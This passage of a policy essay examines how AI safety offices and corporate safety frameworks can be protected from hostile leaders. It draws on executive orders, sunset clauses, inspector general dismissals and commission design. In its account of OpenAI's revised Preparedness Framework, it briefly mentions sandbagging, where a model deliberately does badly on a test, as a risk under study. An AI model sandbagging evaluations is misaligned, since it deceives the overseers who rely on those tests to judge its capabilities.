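These averages are a poor guide to what would happen to a contested order on AI, because many of the revocations were routine cleanup. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and the White House described them all as obsolete or inactive. In 29% of revocations, presidents were revoking orders they had signed themselves, either because they had changed their minds or to clear out orders no longer needed. An order may also remain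 formally in force for decades after everyone has stopped following it.

The statistics are fragile too. In the supplement to *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky found that several of Thrower's main effects could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which other factors the analysis included. The effect of disagreement between presidents, which matters most here, was the most robust.

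Their more useful finding for a designer is that presidents had revoked only 21% of orders that moved, released or committed government assets, compared with 30% of those that mainly set continuing rules or procedures. Land that the government has sold is hard to get back, and information that it has released can't be made secret again. An order that merely sets up a committee has no such protection. A founder limited to an executive order could have the new body publish its test methods and results early, or give copies to other institutions, so that revocation would stop future work without erasing what exists.

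A president can revoke even an executive order that looks settled. Lowande and Poznansky cited President Clinton's order on environmental justice as an example of durable executive action because it had outlasted two later presidents who opposed the work. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a year after their article appeared.

### Executive Order 14110 and the institute that outlived it

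President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The parts that depended directly on the order ended with it. Developers no longer had to report to the government on their most powerful models, and the White House AI Council, which the order had created, lost its legal basis. Other parts continued because somebody in the new administration wanted them or because they had a basis outside the order. Federal departments kept their chief AI officers, a post the White House budget office required again in its own instructions of April 2025. The National Science Foundation continued a pilot scheme to give academic researchers computing power.

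The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute to carry out the tasks that the order gave NIST. Revoking the order removed those instructions but left the department's own authority to run such an office. This fits the finding that agencies created by departments may do slightly better than those created by presidents, though one case can't confirm it.

The same arrangement made the institute easy to change, since the Commerce Department needed no vote in Congress to turn it into CAISI in June 2025. Robertson, in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, described a shift from overall safety towards an aim to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards. The centre still tested models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and its new duties included protecting American companies from foreign regulation the department considered burdensome.

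The institute survived by Lewis's definition, since it kept its place in government and part of its work. A founder who mainly wanted to keep the public informed of AI risks would be less satisfied, because the administration later stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that the House committee approved in 2026, would establish a centre by amending a 2020 AI statute, but it would protect publication only if Congress added a duty to publish.

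The Trump administration has since relied on the same weak instrument. Its June 2026 executive order set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of advanced models, and Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, immediately called on Congress to put the policy into law, Roll Call reported. A later president could revoke the order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their own rules

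Company safety frameworks belong in the second row of the ranking, and both of the best-known examples have changed substantially.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and left it to other company policies. It also removed the "low" and "medium" ratings, leaving only "High" and "Critical". The new version made AI self-improvement its own category and listed further dangers to study, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

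The most important addition allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether they are met. The framework still had force after the revision, since the Critical threshold remained and contributed to the slowdown of Astra in August 2026. The alarm rule OpenAI adopted in 2026 made its practice stricter in another respect.

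Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with a firmer promise not to train or release models above certain levels of danger unless adequate safeguards were already in place. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a new model, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that handled the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The narrower version may have been more realistic, but a company that amends a rule just before having to comply with it gives outsiders little reason to trust the rule.

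In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change. It abandoned its general promise to stop if its safeguards were inadequate and kept a narrower one, to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody.

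That argument may be correct, and if it is, the original promise was a mistake. Still, the most foreseeable difficulty for the promise was that competitors would carry on. A pledge that a company drops when keeping it puts it at a disadvantage can guide the company's planning, but it can't protect a safety function against a leader who has changed their mind.

Anthropic's policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake in the company. OpenAI needed no outside body's consent for its 2025 revision. Anthropic's procedure still did not protect its promise, because it required only consultation with the Trust, not its consent, and the board agreed with management, as MF Global's directors had agreed with Corzine.

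A company could make its framework harder to weaken without giving up the power to correct mistakes. It could publish every proposed amendment some months before it takes effect. California law now requires large developers only to explain material changes within 30 days of making them. The company could also apply the old rules to any model already in training, so management could not loosen a standard for a model that was about to fail it.

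## Deciding whether the mandate should expire

A sunset clause ends a law or mandate on a set date unless someone renews it. Gersen notes in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that statutes that expire this way make up a significant part of Congress's business. A sunset can cancel much of the protection that a statute gives a safety function, because that protection depends on opponents having to repeal the statute.

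### How a sunset changes the default

If the law creating a safety office has a sunset, the office closes unless its supporters assemble enough votes for renewal. Opponents then only have to block renewal, rather than assemble the votes they would need to repeal a permanent law.

Suppose that passing any law requires the consent of a lower house, an upper house and a president, leaving aside Congress's power to override a veto. A new president opposes the office, but both houses still support it. If the law that created the office is permanent, the office survives because the president cannot repeal the law alone. But if the law expires that year, the president can close the office by refusing to sign the renewal.

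| Veto holders who support the office | Permanent law | Law that has reached its sunset |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Office survives | Office survives |
| Two | Office survives | Office closes |
| One | Office survives | Office closes |
| None | Office closes | Office closes |

If each of the three veto holders independently has an 80% chance of supporting the office, a temporary office, which needs all three to renew it, has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of surviving. A permanent office needs only one of them to block repeal, so its chance is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. Adding a committee chair who can keep any bill from reaching a vote, and who is equally likely to support the office, lowers the temporary office's chance to 41% and raises the permanent office's to 99.8%.

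51% is probably too low for a popular office, because real votes are not independent and supporters can bargain or attach the renewal to a bill that has to pass. But supporters must win renewal again at every new expiry date. A hostile successor can also let a mandate lapse without signing or announcing anything, which makes the loss harder to notice than a repeal.

The same problem can arise in a company. If a board approves a safety team's mandate for two years, a chief executive who prepares the board's agenda can leave the renewal off it. Company charters also contain expiry conditions, including one on Anthropic's founder share.

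### What an expiry date can buy

The usual reason to accept a sunset is that the law would not pass without one. According to Lawfare, Congress gave the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 an expiry date because of serious concerns about the powers it contained. Scheffler described this kind of trade between passage and durability. A founder whose only alternative is no office should usually accept a sunset, since a temporary office can at least build staff, methods and a record before the renewal vote.

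Expiry dates may also keep laws up to date. Adler and Walker (2020) argue that partisan deadlock leaves major statutes to age while agencies keep applying them to new problems. They want Congress to make key legislation temporary to give itself a reason to revisit old laws (The Regulatory Review, *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*). Kysar (2011), however, argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

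The history of the 2015 cybersecurity law supports Kysar so far. The law predates generative AI. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share intelligence about threats, wants it to cover dangers such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its outputs. But when Congress first renewed the law, in November 2025, it changed only the expiration date, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). A year later Congress still had not agreed on an update.

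US states offer broader evidence because many of them schedule agencies to close unless the legislature renews them. A 2025 study by Jones and Quandt examined the economic effects of state sunset laws. According to Quandt's summary, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, sunsets that applied to whole agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, although the size and durability of those gains varied between states. Sunsets worked best when expiry was a credible threat and renewal was an active choice; otherwise, the dates became "symbolic deadlines".

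These were economic gains, and an agency could produce some of them by checking less. A sunset review has force only if the legislature might let the office close, which is what the founder of a safety function wants to prevent.

### Watchdogs that reached their end dates

Congress passed the independent counsel law in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, so that someone outside the attorney general's control could investigate senior officials. The attorney general requested an appointment and a panel of three judges made it. The law had a five-year sunset. Congress renewed it in the 1980s but let it lapse at the end of 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Provisions*. By then, Lawrence Walsh's long investigation of the Reagan administration's Iran-Contra affair had made the office unpopular with many Republicans.

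During the lapse, Attorney General Janet Reno used Justice Department regulations to appoint Robert Fiske to investigate Whitewater, a property venture involving President Clinton. The function therefore continued in some form, but only because the attorney general was willing to appoint someone. Congress revived the law in June 1994 for another five years. Kenneth Starr's investigation of Clinton then turned many Democrats against the statute as well.

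In March 1999, Attorney General Janet Reno told a Senate committee that the Justice Department had "decided reluctantly to oppose reauthorization" of the independent counsel law (*Statement of Janet Reno, Attorney General*, 1999). Two Republican and two Democratic senators proposed renewing it for another five years with substantial changes (*Independent Counsel Reform Act of 1999*, Congressional Record). The law still expired on 30 June 1999, and its opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. Justice Department regulations now provide for special counsels instead. The attorney general ultimately controls these counsels and can overrule their decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* (2002).

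The sunset did not necessarily do harm. Reno's department had administered the law since 1978, and critics in both parties thought some investigations had gone too far. A permanent law would have preserved the office's faults as well as its independence.

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction also closed on a fixed date, 31 January 2026. Congress created the office in 2008 to prevent abuse of the money for rebuilding the country, which came to $148.2 billion. According to Lawfare, the 2025 defence authorisation act set the closing date and required a final audit. Other inspectors general kept reporting to Congress on Afghanistan, and the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Enduring Sentinel and Other U.S. Government Activities Related to Afghanistan* (2026) covers the first quarter of that year.

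An end date suits a body like this one, whose work shrinks as the money runs out, but the work of testing AI models continues as long as developers keep releasing new ones.

### Laws that the executive wanted to keep

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a government power rather than a safety function, lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also pick up Americans' communications, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and has set a new date at each renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

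Since the executive has to ask for renewal, Congress can demand something in return. The 2024 renewal of FISA Section 702 made more than 50 changes, according to House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*. It wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law. Those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the law, because the FBI already had the procedures before it passed.

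In 2026 the expiry date gave Congress influence over an appointment too. President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats who normally supported section 702 refused to extend it unless Trump reversed the choice. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House rejected a short extension on 11 June by 198 votes to 218, with 19 Republicans voting against it. The law expired the next day.

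Collection continued because a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that the existing orders last until 17 March 2027. The clause also preserves legal protection for companies that comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that nobody had tested such an arrangement in court, although the surveillance court had accepted similar wording in an earlier law in 2008.

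In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Civil liberties groups wanted to leave the decision to the next Congress. Demand Progress expected supporters of a warrant requirement to have more leverage then (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026).

The 2015 cybersecurity law has followed a more erratic course. It protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about threats with the government or one another. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the sequence:

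- The law expired on 30 September 2025 and remained lapsed until 12 November.
- An extension ran to 30 January 2026, and a second lapse lasted until 3 February.
- Another extension ran to 30 September 2026.
- A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026.

The February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This benefited companies that had shared information during the gaps, but they could not have counted on it at the time.

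The law has a lot of support. The White House asked for a ten-year renewal, a House committee voted unanimously to renew it to 2035, and 35 business groups lobbied for a long extension in the annual defence bill, as Starks reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). The main obstacle was Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible. He would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The expiry date gave one senator bargaining power that he would not have had if the law were permanent.

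The practical damage seems small so far. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from taking part. *After the sunset*, an article on temporary legislation, argues that such laws can influence behaviour even after they expire. Companies that already have staff and systems for sharing may have their own reasons to continue.

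### Who loses when a mandate lapses

Congress extended the cybersecurity law three times in a year, though broad support did not secure a long renewal. It probably helps that companies lose legal protection if the law lapses and that the administration wants their information. Section 702 lapsed despite the influence of the intelligence agencies, which stood to lose an important power, because enough members of Congress wanted something else more. The agencies quickly asked for the power back.

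The end of the independent counsel law removed a threat to the president and senior officials. The public may have lost something, but no powerful group lost money or authority that it used every day. The agencies that spent money in Afghanistan were likewise freed from an auditor, though most of that auditor's work was over.

A safety function is more like the independent counsel than section 702, because the leader it constrains is also the one whose support would most help renew it. That is a strong reason to make its mandate permanent, although four cases can't establish a rule.

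A founder who cannot avoid a sunset clause could give a powerful group a reason to support renewal. For example, a statute might protect AI developers from some lawsuits over information they give to a testing office, and end that protection if the office closes. Developers would then have a reason to lobby to keep the office open. But they would also gain influence over its terms, and might prefer an office that tests very little.

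Five years is a popular length for a mandate but probably a poor one, because new US agencies appear to be at greatest risk at around that age.

### Alternatives to an expiry date

A statute can require a full public review every few years while the mandate stays in force, so opponents would still need the votes to repeal it. Legislators may ignore such a review, as the state evidence suggests, because nothing happens if they do. That weakness is tolerable for a safety function because the office would survive, even if it became outdated, whereas it would close if legislators neglected to renew an expiring mandate.

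If lawmakers insist on an expiry date, a continuation clause can stop a deadlock from closing the office. The independent counsel law's clause let pending investigations continue until the counsel judged them complete, according to the U.S. Code's *Termination of effect of chapter*. Like the transition clause for section 702, it covered only work already under way, and after June 1999 the judges could not appoint anyone new.

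A safety function needs broader wording that continues its mandate, staff and powers until the legislature votes to renew or end it. Opponents may object that this amounts to a permanent law, which is nearly true. An automatic two-year extension would be easier to obtain and would keep the office running past one congressional election.

A better arrangement is to make the leader's power expire and leave the safeguard permanent. Section 702 partly works this way. The original 1978 act created the surveillance court, which did not expire with section 702 and could approve collection for no more than a year at a time.

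A statute on AI could set a similar limit on developers. Permission to train models above a certain level of capability might last six months, and a company could renew it only with a new assessment from its safety function. A chief executive who closed the function would lose the permission when it expired. A board could adopt the same rule, but would need to make it hard for later leaders to repeal.

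This arrangement fails if the safety function approves every renewal without a serious check, and it will face heavy pressure to approve when the power is valuable. A leader may also seek authority elsewhere. Six days before section 702 expired, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have officials draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap. A drafter should specify that no other law or order permits the activity once permission has expired.

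## Protecting the person in charge: inspectors general

A permanent mandate can keep an office open without protecting the person who runs it. That person needs removal protection, a legal limit on when or how a leader may dismiss an officeholder. Most US inspectors general have a weak form of it. A president can dismiss them for any reason but, since 2008, has had to tell Congress 30 days beforehand. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 of them in one evening without telling Congress first.

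### How the office works

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after Watergate. The Senate committee behind it wanted to end the conflict of interest in officials controlling the audits of their own programmes. The Act began with 12 inspectors general. By July 2026 there were 70 statutory inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

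The president appoints 35 inspectors general, including those in the Cabinet departments, and the Senate confirms them. The heads of smaller agencies and of some congressional bodies appoint the other 35. The law requires whoever appoints them to ignore party affiliation and choose people for their integrity and ability in fields such as auditing and law. All but two have no fixed term.

An inspector general can obtain the department's records directly, issue subpoenas and hire staff independently. The head of the department cannot block an audit or investigation except, in some cases, on national security grounds. But an inspector general cannot order the department to change anything, so the office's influence depends on who reads its reports.

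The Act therefore requires inspectors general to report both to the department's head and to Congress. Twice a year, the inspector general sends the head a summary of the office's work. The head may add comments but must send the summary to Congress unaltered within 30 days. If the inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must forward that report to Congress within seven days. The office must also post its audits on its own website within three days of finishing them. A hostile head can publicly disagree with a finding but cannot lawfully keep an ordinary audit from Congress.

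The rules on dismissal vary more than the powers do.

| Inspector general of | Who can dismiss | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A Cabinet department or large agency | The president | 30 days' written notice to Congress, with reasons |
| An agency run by a board or commission | The board or commission | Two-thirds of its members agree in writing |
| The Postal Service | The postal governors, with the postal regulator | Seven of nine governors and three regulatory commissioners agree, and only for cause |
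| The Capitol Police | The police board | A unanimous vote |

The Postal Service's inspector general has the strongest protection, because he or she can be dismissed only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and only if two separate bodies agree that the cause exists. No one can veto the dismissal of the Cabinet departments' inspectors general, who oversee far more money.

### From Reagan's removals to the 2022 amendments

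The original Act required a president to give Congress reasons for removing an inspector general, but not in advance. When Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, he dismissed all of the about 15 inspectors general then serving. Members of Congress objected, and Reagan later reappointed about a third of them.

After Reagan's removals, presidents of both parties avoided mass removals at changes of administration, according to the inspectors general who sued in 2025 (JURIST, *US Inspectors General sue Trump administration for unlawful termination*). The law can't explain most of that restraint, because three new presidents took office between Reagan's removals and 2008, a period when no notice rule existed. They probably expected a political fight that they didn't think was worth having.

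Congress extended the system to many smaller agencies in 1988 and gave the larger offices their own budget lines. The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 addressed the timing problem that Reagan's removals had exposed by requiring written reasons 30 days before a removal or transfer, so that lawmakers could object while the inspector general was still in office. It also set up a council of inspectors general, with a committee to investigate members accused of misconduct. The committee partly addresses the concern that protecting inspectors general from dismissal also makes them hard to correct. A 2016 amendment strengthened their access to records after departments had argued that other laws let them withhold some.

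A president could satisfy the 2008 rule by giving Congress a vague reason. In 2009 Barack Obama removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of the agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme, and at first told Congress only that he no longer had full confidence in him. Trump gave much the same reason in April 2020 for removing Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had alerted Congress to the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Six weeks later Trump removed Steve Linick, the State Department's inspector general.

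Atkinson and Linick both went on leave immediately, so neither could finish any work during the 30 days Congress had to object. Trump also chose acting replacements from outside the inspector general offices. Linick's replacement, Stephen Akard, ran another office in the State Department, the organisation he now had to audit.

Congress responded in 2022 with amendments aimed at each of these moves:

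- The notice to Congress must contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", and must disclose any inquiry into the inspector general concerned.
- A president has less freedom to put an inspector general on leave.
- A deputy whom the inspector general has named in advance takes over automatically. The president may choose someone else only after 30 days' notice to Congress, and only from people who had worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 days of the previous year.
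- The president must explain to Congress why a post has stayed vacant for a long time without a nominee.

President Biden removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general under these rules in 2024, so a president willing to follow them could still remove an inspector general. The rules did not specify what would happen if a president sent no notice.

### The dismissals of 24 January 2025

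Four days into his second term, Trump dismissed the inspectors general of all but two Cabinet departments, along with several from other agencies. Each received the same two-sentence White House email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason, according to AP's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* (2025). Their departments then cut off their access to email, phones, computers and buildings.

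Most press accounts say Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 early in the term, perhaps because it includes Paul Martin of the US Agency for International Development. Trump dismissed Martin in February, a day after Martin's office published a critical report on the effects of dismantling the agency.

Trump told reporters that he didn't know the inspectors general, that some people thought they were unfair or not up to the job, and that removing them was "a very standard thing to do". A White House statement called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". Neither statement gave the case-specific reasons that the 2022 amendments require. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump asking him to provide the missing notice immediately. Eight months later they had received no reply, according to CBS News'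 *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

### Judge Reyes's ruling

Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued on 12 February 2025. They came from the departments of Defense, State, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and from the Small Business Administration. They asked the court for a declaration that they still held their posts, an order to stop the government from obstructing them, and back pay.

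The government argued that the notice rule was an unconstitutional limit on the president's power to dismiss officials. Soskin (2025), another of the dismissed inspectors general, agreed. He argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* that the Constitution lets a president remove such officials at will, with only narrow exceptions that did not apply.

In a ruling on 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious." But she refused to reinstate anyone.

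An injunction requires irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later remedy, usually money, could not repair. Reyes reasoned that the eight had lost at most 30 days of work through the missing notice, because if she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress a proper notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later. She found that this loss was not irreparable and called the failure to give notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides*.

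Reyes assumed, without deciding, that the notice rule was constitutional, and she postponed the claim for back pay. The Supreme Court was about to hear *Trump v. Slaughter*, on the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025) quotes Reyes as saying that limits on presidential removal already stood on "thin—and rapidly melting—ice". Her emphatic remark about the violation was therefore not a final judgment on the claims.

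The case started moving again after the Supreme Court (2026) decided *Slaughter* in the president's favour on 29 June. The two sides filed a joint report on 13 July. A week later Reyes told them to request, by 3 August, a conference in the week of 24 August on the summary judgment motions they planned to file, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Summary judgment would let her decide the remaining claims without a trial. Eighteen months after the emails, the eight had won no relief.

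Reyes's reasoning on reinstatement is hard to fault under ordinary injunction law, but it makes the notice rule almost unenforceable in court. A president who skips the notice can always send one later, so the harm to the inspector general is never more than the loss of a month's work. Reyes seems to have seen this problem, since she said at a hearing in March that she was uncomfortable with letting the president break the law without consequence.

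From a designer's point of view, the court also measured harm to the wrong people. The notice period exists mainly so that Congress can object before a removal takes effect, and Congress lost that chance. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors general but were not parties to the case.

### Who imposes the cost

A duty to give notice deters a leader from dismissing an inspector general only if someone will impose consequences. In 2025, Congress and the courts were the most likely to do so. The president's party controlled both houses, and the letter from the Judiciary Committee's leaders went unanswered. The Senate could have refused to confirm replacements until the notices arrived, but that summer it confirmed Cheryl Mason as inspector general for Veterans Affairs, where she had been a senior adviser to the secretary she would now oversee.

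Refusing to confirm Mason would have been an awkward sanction anyway, because it would have left the post with an acting head whom the president could replace. The 2022 amendments require the replacement to come from the inspectors general's offices, but many people there remain eligible. By the time of Reyes's ruling, Trump had replaced acting heads at three offices. One was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. The order of events doesn't prove why Rocque was replaced, but warning Congress did not prevent it.

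Back pay is the main remedy still available to the eight inspectors general. Like the severance that MF Global owed Michael Roseman, its first chief risk officer, it compensates the person who was removed but leaves the successor in charge of the office. If a court valued the missing notice at a month's salary, a government could easily afford to ignore the notice rule.

A stronger notice rule would specify what happens when it is broken. A statute could provide that a dismissal has no effect until Congress has received the reasons and the notice period has run, and that the inspector general keeps full access to staff and records until then. It could also direct courts to reinstate anyone removed early, without requiring proof of irreparable harm. A longer notice period would help too, since Reyes's reasoning depended heavily on how little an inspector general could do in 30 days. Six months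 would be enough to finish an investigation.

Even a well-enforced notice rule only delays a president who is willing to wait. Preventing a removal takes either someone else who can veto it, as at the Postal Service, or a rule that allows removal only for cause. The Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on removal have made both protections legally doubtful for officials the president appoints, although the Congressional Research Service considers the rulings' effect on inspectors general unclear. For-cause rules can also keep a poor inspector general in office, because poor performance is often hard to prove.

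Companies do not face the constitutional problem. A company could write into its bylaws and the safety head's contract that a dismissal takes effect only after the independent directors receive written reasons and vote for it, and that the head keeps system access until the vote. The inspectors general lost their devices and building passes almost at once, and without them they could not do the job, whatever their legal status. The vote would add no protection if the directors usually side with the chief executive, as MF Global's did.

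### Whether the offices survived their heads

All the offices whose heads Trump dismissed in January and February 2025 still exist, and their statutory powers are unchanged. One of them, the inspector general's office of the US Agency for International Development, has outlived most of the agency. It now oversees aid money that the State Department manages, and Congress continued to fund it for 2026. The president had lawful power over the inspector general but needed Congress to abolish the office, which fits the general finding that agencies created by statute last longer.

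Inspector general vacancies stayed high through 2025 and 2026, partly because the president was slow to nominate candidates and the Senate was slow to consider them. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were among those without a confirmed inspector general when NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* examined the new appointees. People disagree about how much a vacancy matters. The council of inspectors general told Senate leaders in 2016 that a permanent head has more authority to set policy and looks more independent. Some staff surveyed by Congress's audit office thought acting heads, usually career officials with the same legal powers, were just as independent.

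A compliant permanent inspector general may do more damage than a vacancy. Eleven current and former staff told NOTUS that some new inspectors general had promoted the president and his appointees in ways that conflicted with their offices' independence. Press reports also describe political appointees in management posts below the inspector general, which the Congressional Research Service calls a marked break with precedent. The Act's appointment rules offer little defence because the president and a majority of the Senate decide who has the integrity and ability the rules require.

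According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*, staffing in the Cabinet departments' inspector general offices also fell by an average of 10% in the administration's first year, and the administration projected a further fall of 9%, for a total of about 18%. The Treasury's office lost nearly a third of its staff, according to a report by House Democrats covered in Bloomberg Government's *DOGE 'Starved' Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026). Much of the decline came from a program that paid employees across the government to resign, so it is weak evidence that anyone singled out the watchdogs.

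Inspector general offices are also producing less. In the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, those in Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and about a quarter fewer investigative reports than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to Partnership for Public Service figures reported by NOTUS. The Partnership revised its analysis in August because government shutdowns had affected when the offices released their half-yearly reports, and because it had found a better way to count Veterans Affairs audits. The revised *Oversight diminished* (2026) still found declines in both audits and investigations.

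Staff losses could account for most of the fall in audits. If the offices were 10% to 18% smaller during those months, a 15% fall in audits means between 6% fewer and 4% more per employee, which is close to no change. A 25% fall in investigative reports means 9% to 17% fewer per employee. These are rough calculations from averages, but they suggest that something besides staffing held back investigations, which are more likely than audits to accuse a particular person.

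It is hard to tell how much of this the dismissals caused, because only two Cabinet departments kept their inspectors general in January 2025, leaving few to compare with the departments that lost theirs. All of the offices also faced government-wide staff cuts and shutdowns, and several lost their websites when the White House withheld money from the inspectors general's council.

Totals also don't show what the reports were about. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning research group, found that few inspectors general had published investigations into alleged illegality, self-dealing or mismanagement by the administration during its first nine months. It suggested that congressional inaction and fear of retribution might be contributing. Some investigations may also have been unfinished, since nine months is a short time for a serious one.

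The offices may also be shifting towards work that the leadership wants done. In March 2026 Trump included inspectors general in a new task force on fraud in federal programmes. Preventing fraud has been one of their duties since 1978, and the Biden administration also involved them in designing anti-fraud measures. But an inspector general who helps to design a control may later have to audit it. Fraud work also leaves less time for investigating the people who run the government, and an office that does fewer of those investigations can still show impressive savings in its half-yearly report. How often the offices publish findings against their own department's leaders, compared with the years before 2025, would be a better measure of whether they still work as intended.

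## Using a commission or placing the function outside the leader's reach

An inspector general is one person, whom a president can remove with one email. A commission divides the same authority among several people whose terms end in different years. For most of the past century, Congress also barred presidents from removing many commissioners without cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Most similar bodies have probably lost it too.

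### How a commission slows a new leader

The FTC has the classic commission design. The president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Until the ruling, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Suppose a commission's five members serve seven-year terms that end at equal intervals, so a seat opens every 1.4 years. Suppose also that nobody resigns and that the Senate confirms every nominee at once. A new president who faces five opponents on the commission needs three seats for a majority. The first seat opens within 1.4 years and the third opens 2.8 years after that, so the president waits between 2.8 and 4.2 years, or 3.5 on average, which is most of a four-year term.

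The party limit shortens a new president's wait for a majority. It prevents the previous president from leaving five allies behind, so the new one starts with at most three opponents and needs to replace only one of them. The first seat to open has a 60% chance of belonging to an opponent, and the average wait falls to 1.4 years. But the limit also reserves two seats that the president's party can never fill, and their holders can publish dissents and tell Congress what the majority is doing.

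| Commission the new president inherits | Wait for a majority with a for-cause rule | Wait without one |
|---|---|---|
| Five opponents, no party limit | 2.8 to 4.2 years (average 3.5) | Until the Senate confirms replacements |
| Three opponents and two allies, with a party limit | 0 to 4.2 years (average 1.4) | None, because the two allies remain after the president dismisses the opponents |

President Trump inherited an FTC with three Democrats and two Republicans. The departing chair resigned her seat within weeks, as is customary, which left two commissioners from each party. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Republicans would have had a majority soon anyway, once the Senate confirmed a new Republican commissioner, so the main effect of the dismissals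 was to remove the minority.

A founder who mainly wants to delay a hostile leader can add seats and lengthen terms. The US Federal Reserve has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, so a seat opens every two years. A president who relied on expiring terms would need six to eight years to fill four seats, although governors often leave early.

### Why the Court struck down the for-cause rule

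The rule had rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term without stating a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. The Court sided with the executor because it saw the FTC as an agency that aided Congress and the courts and used none of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

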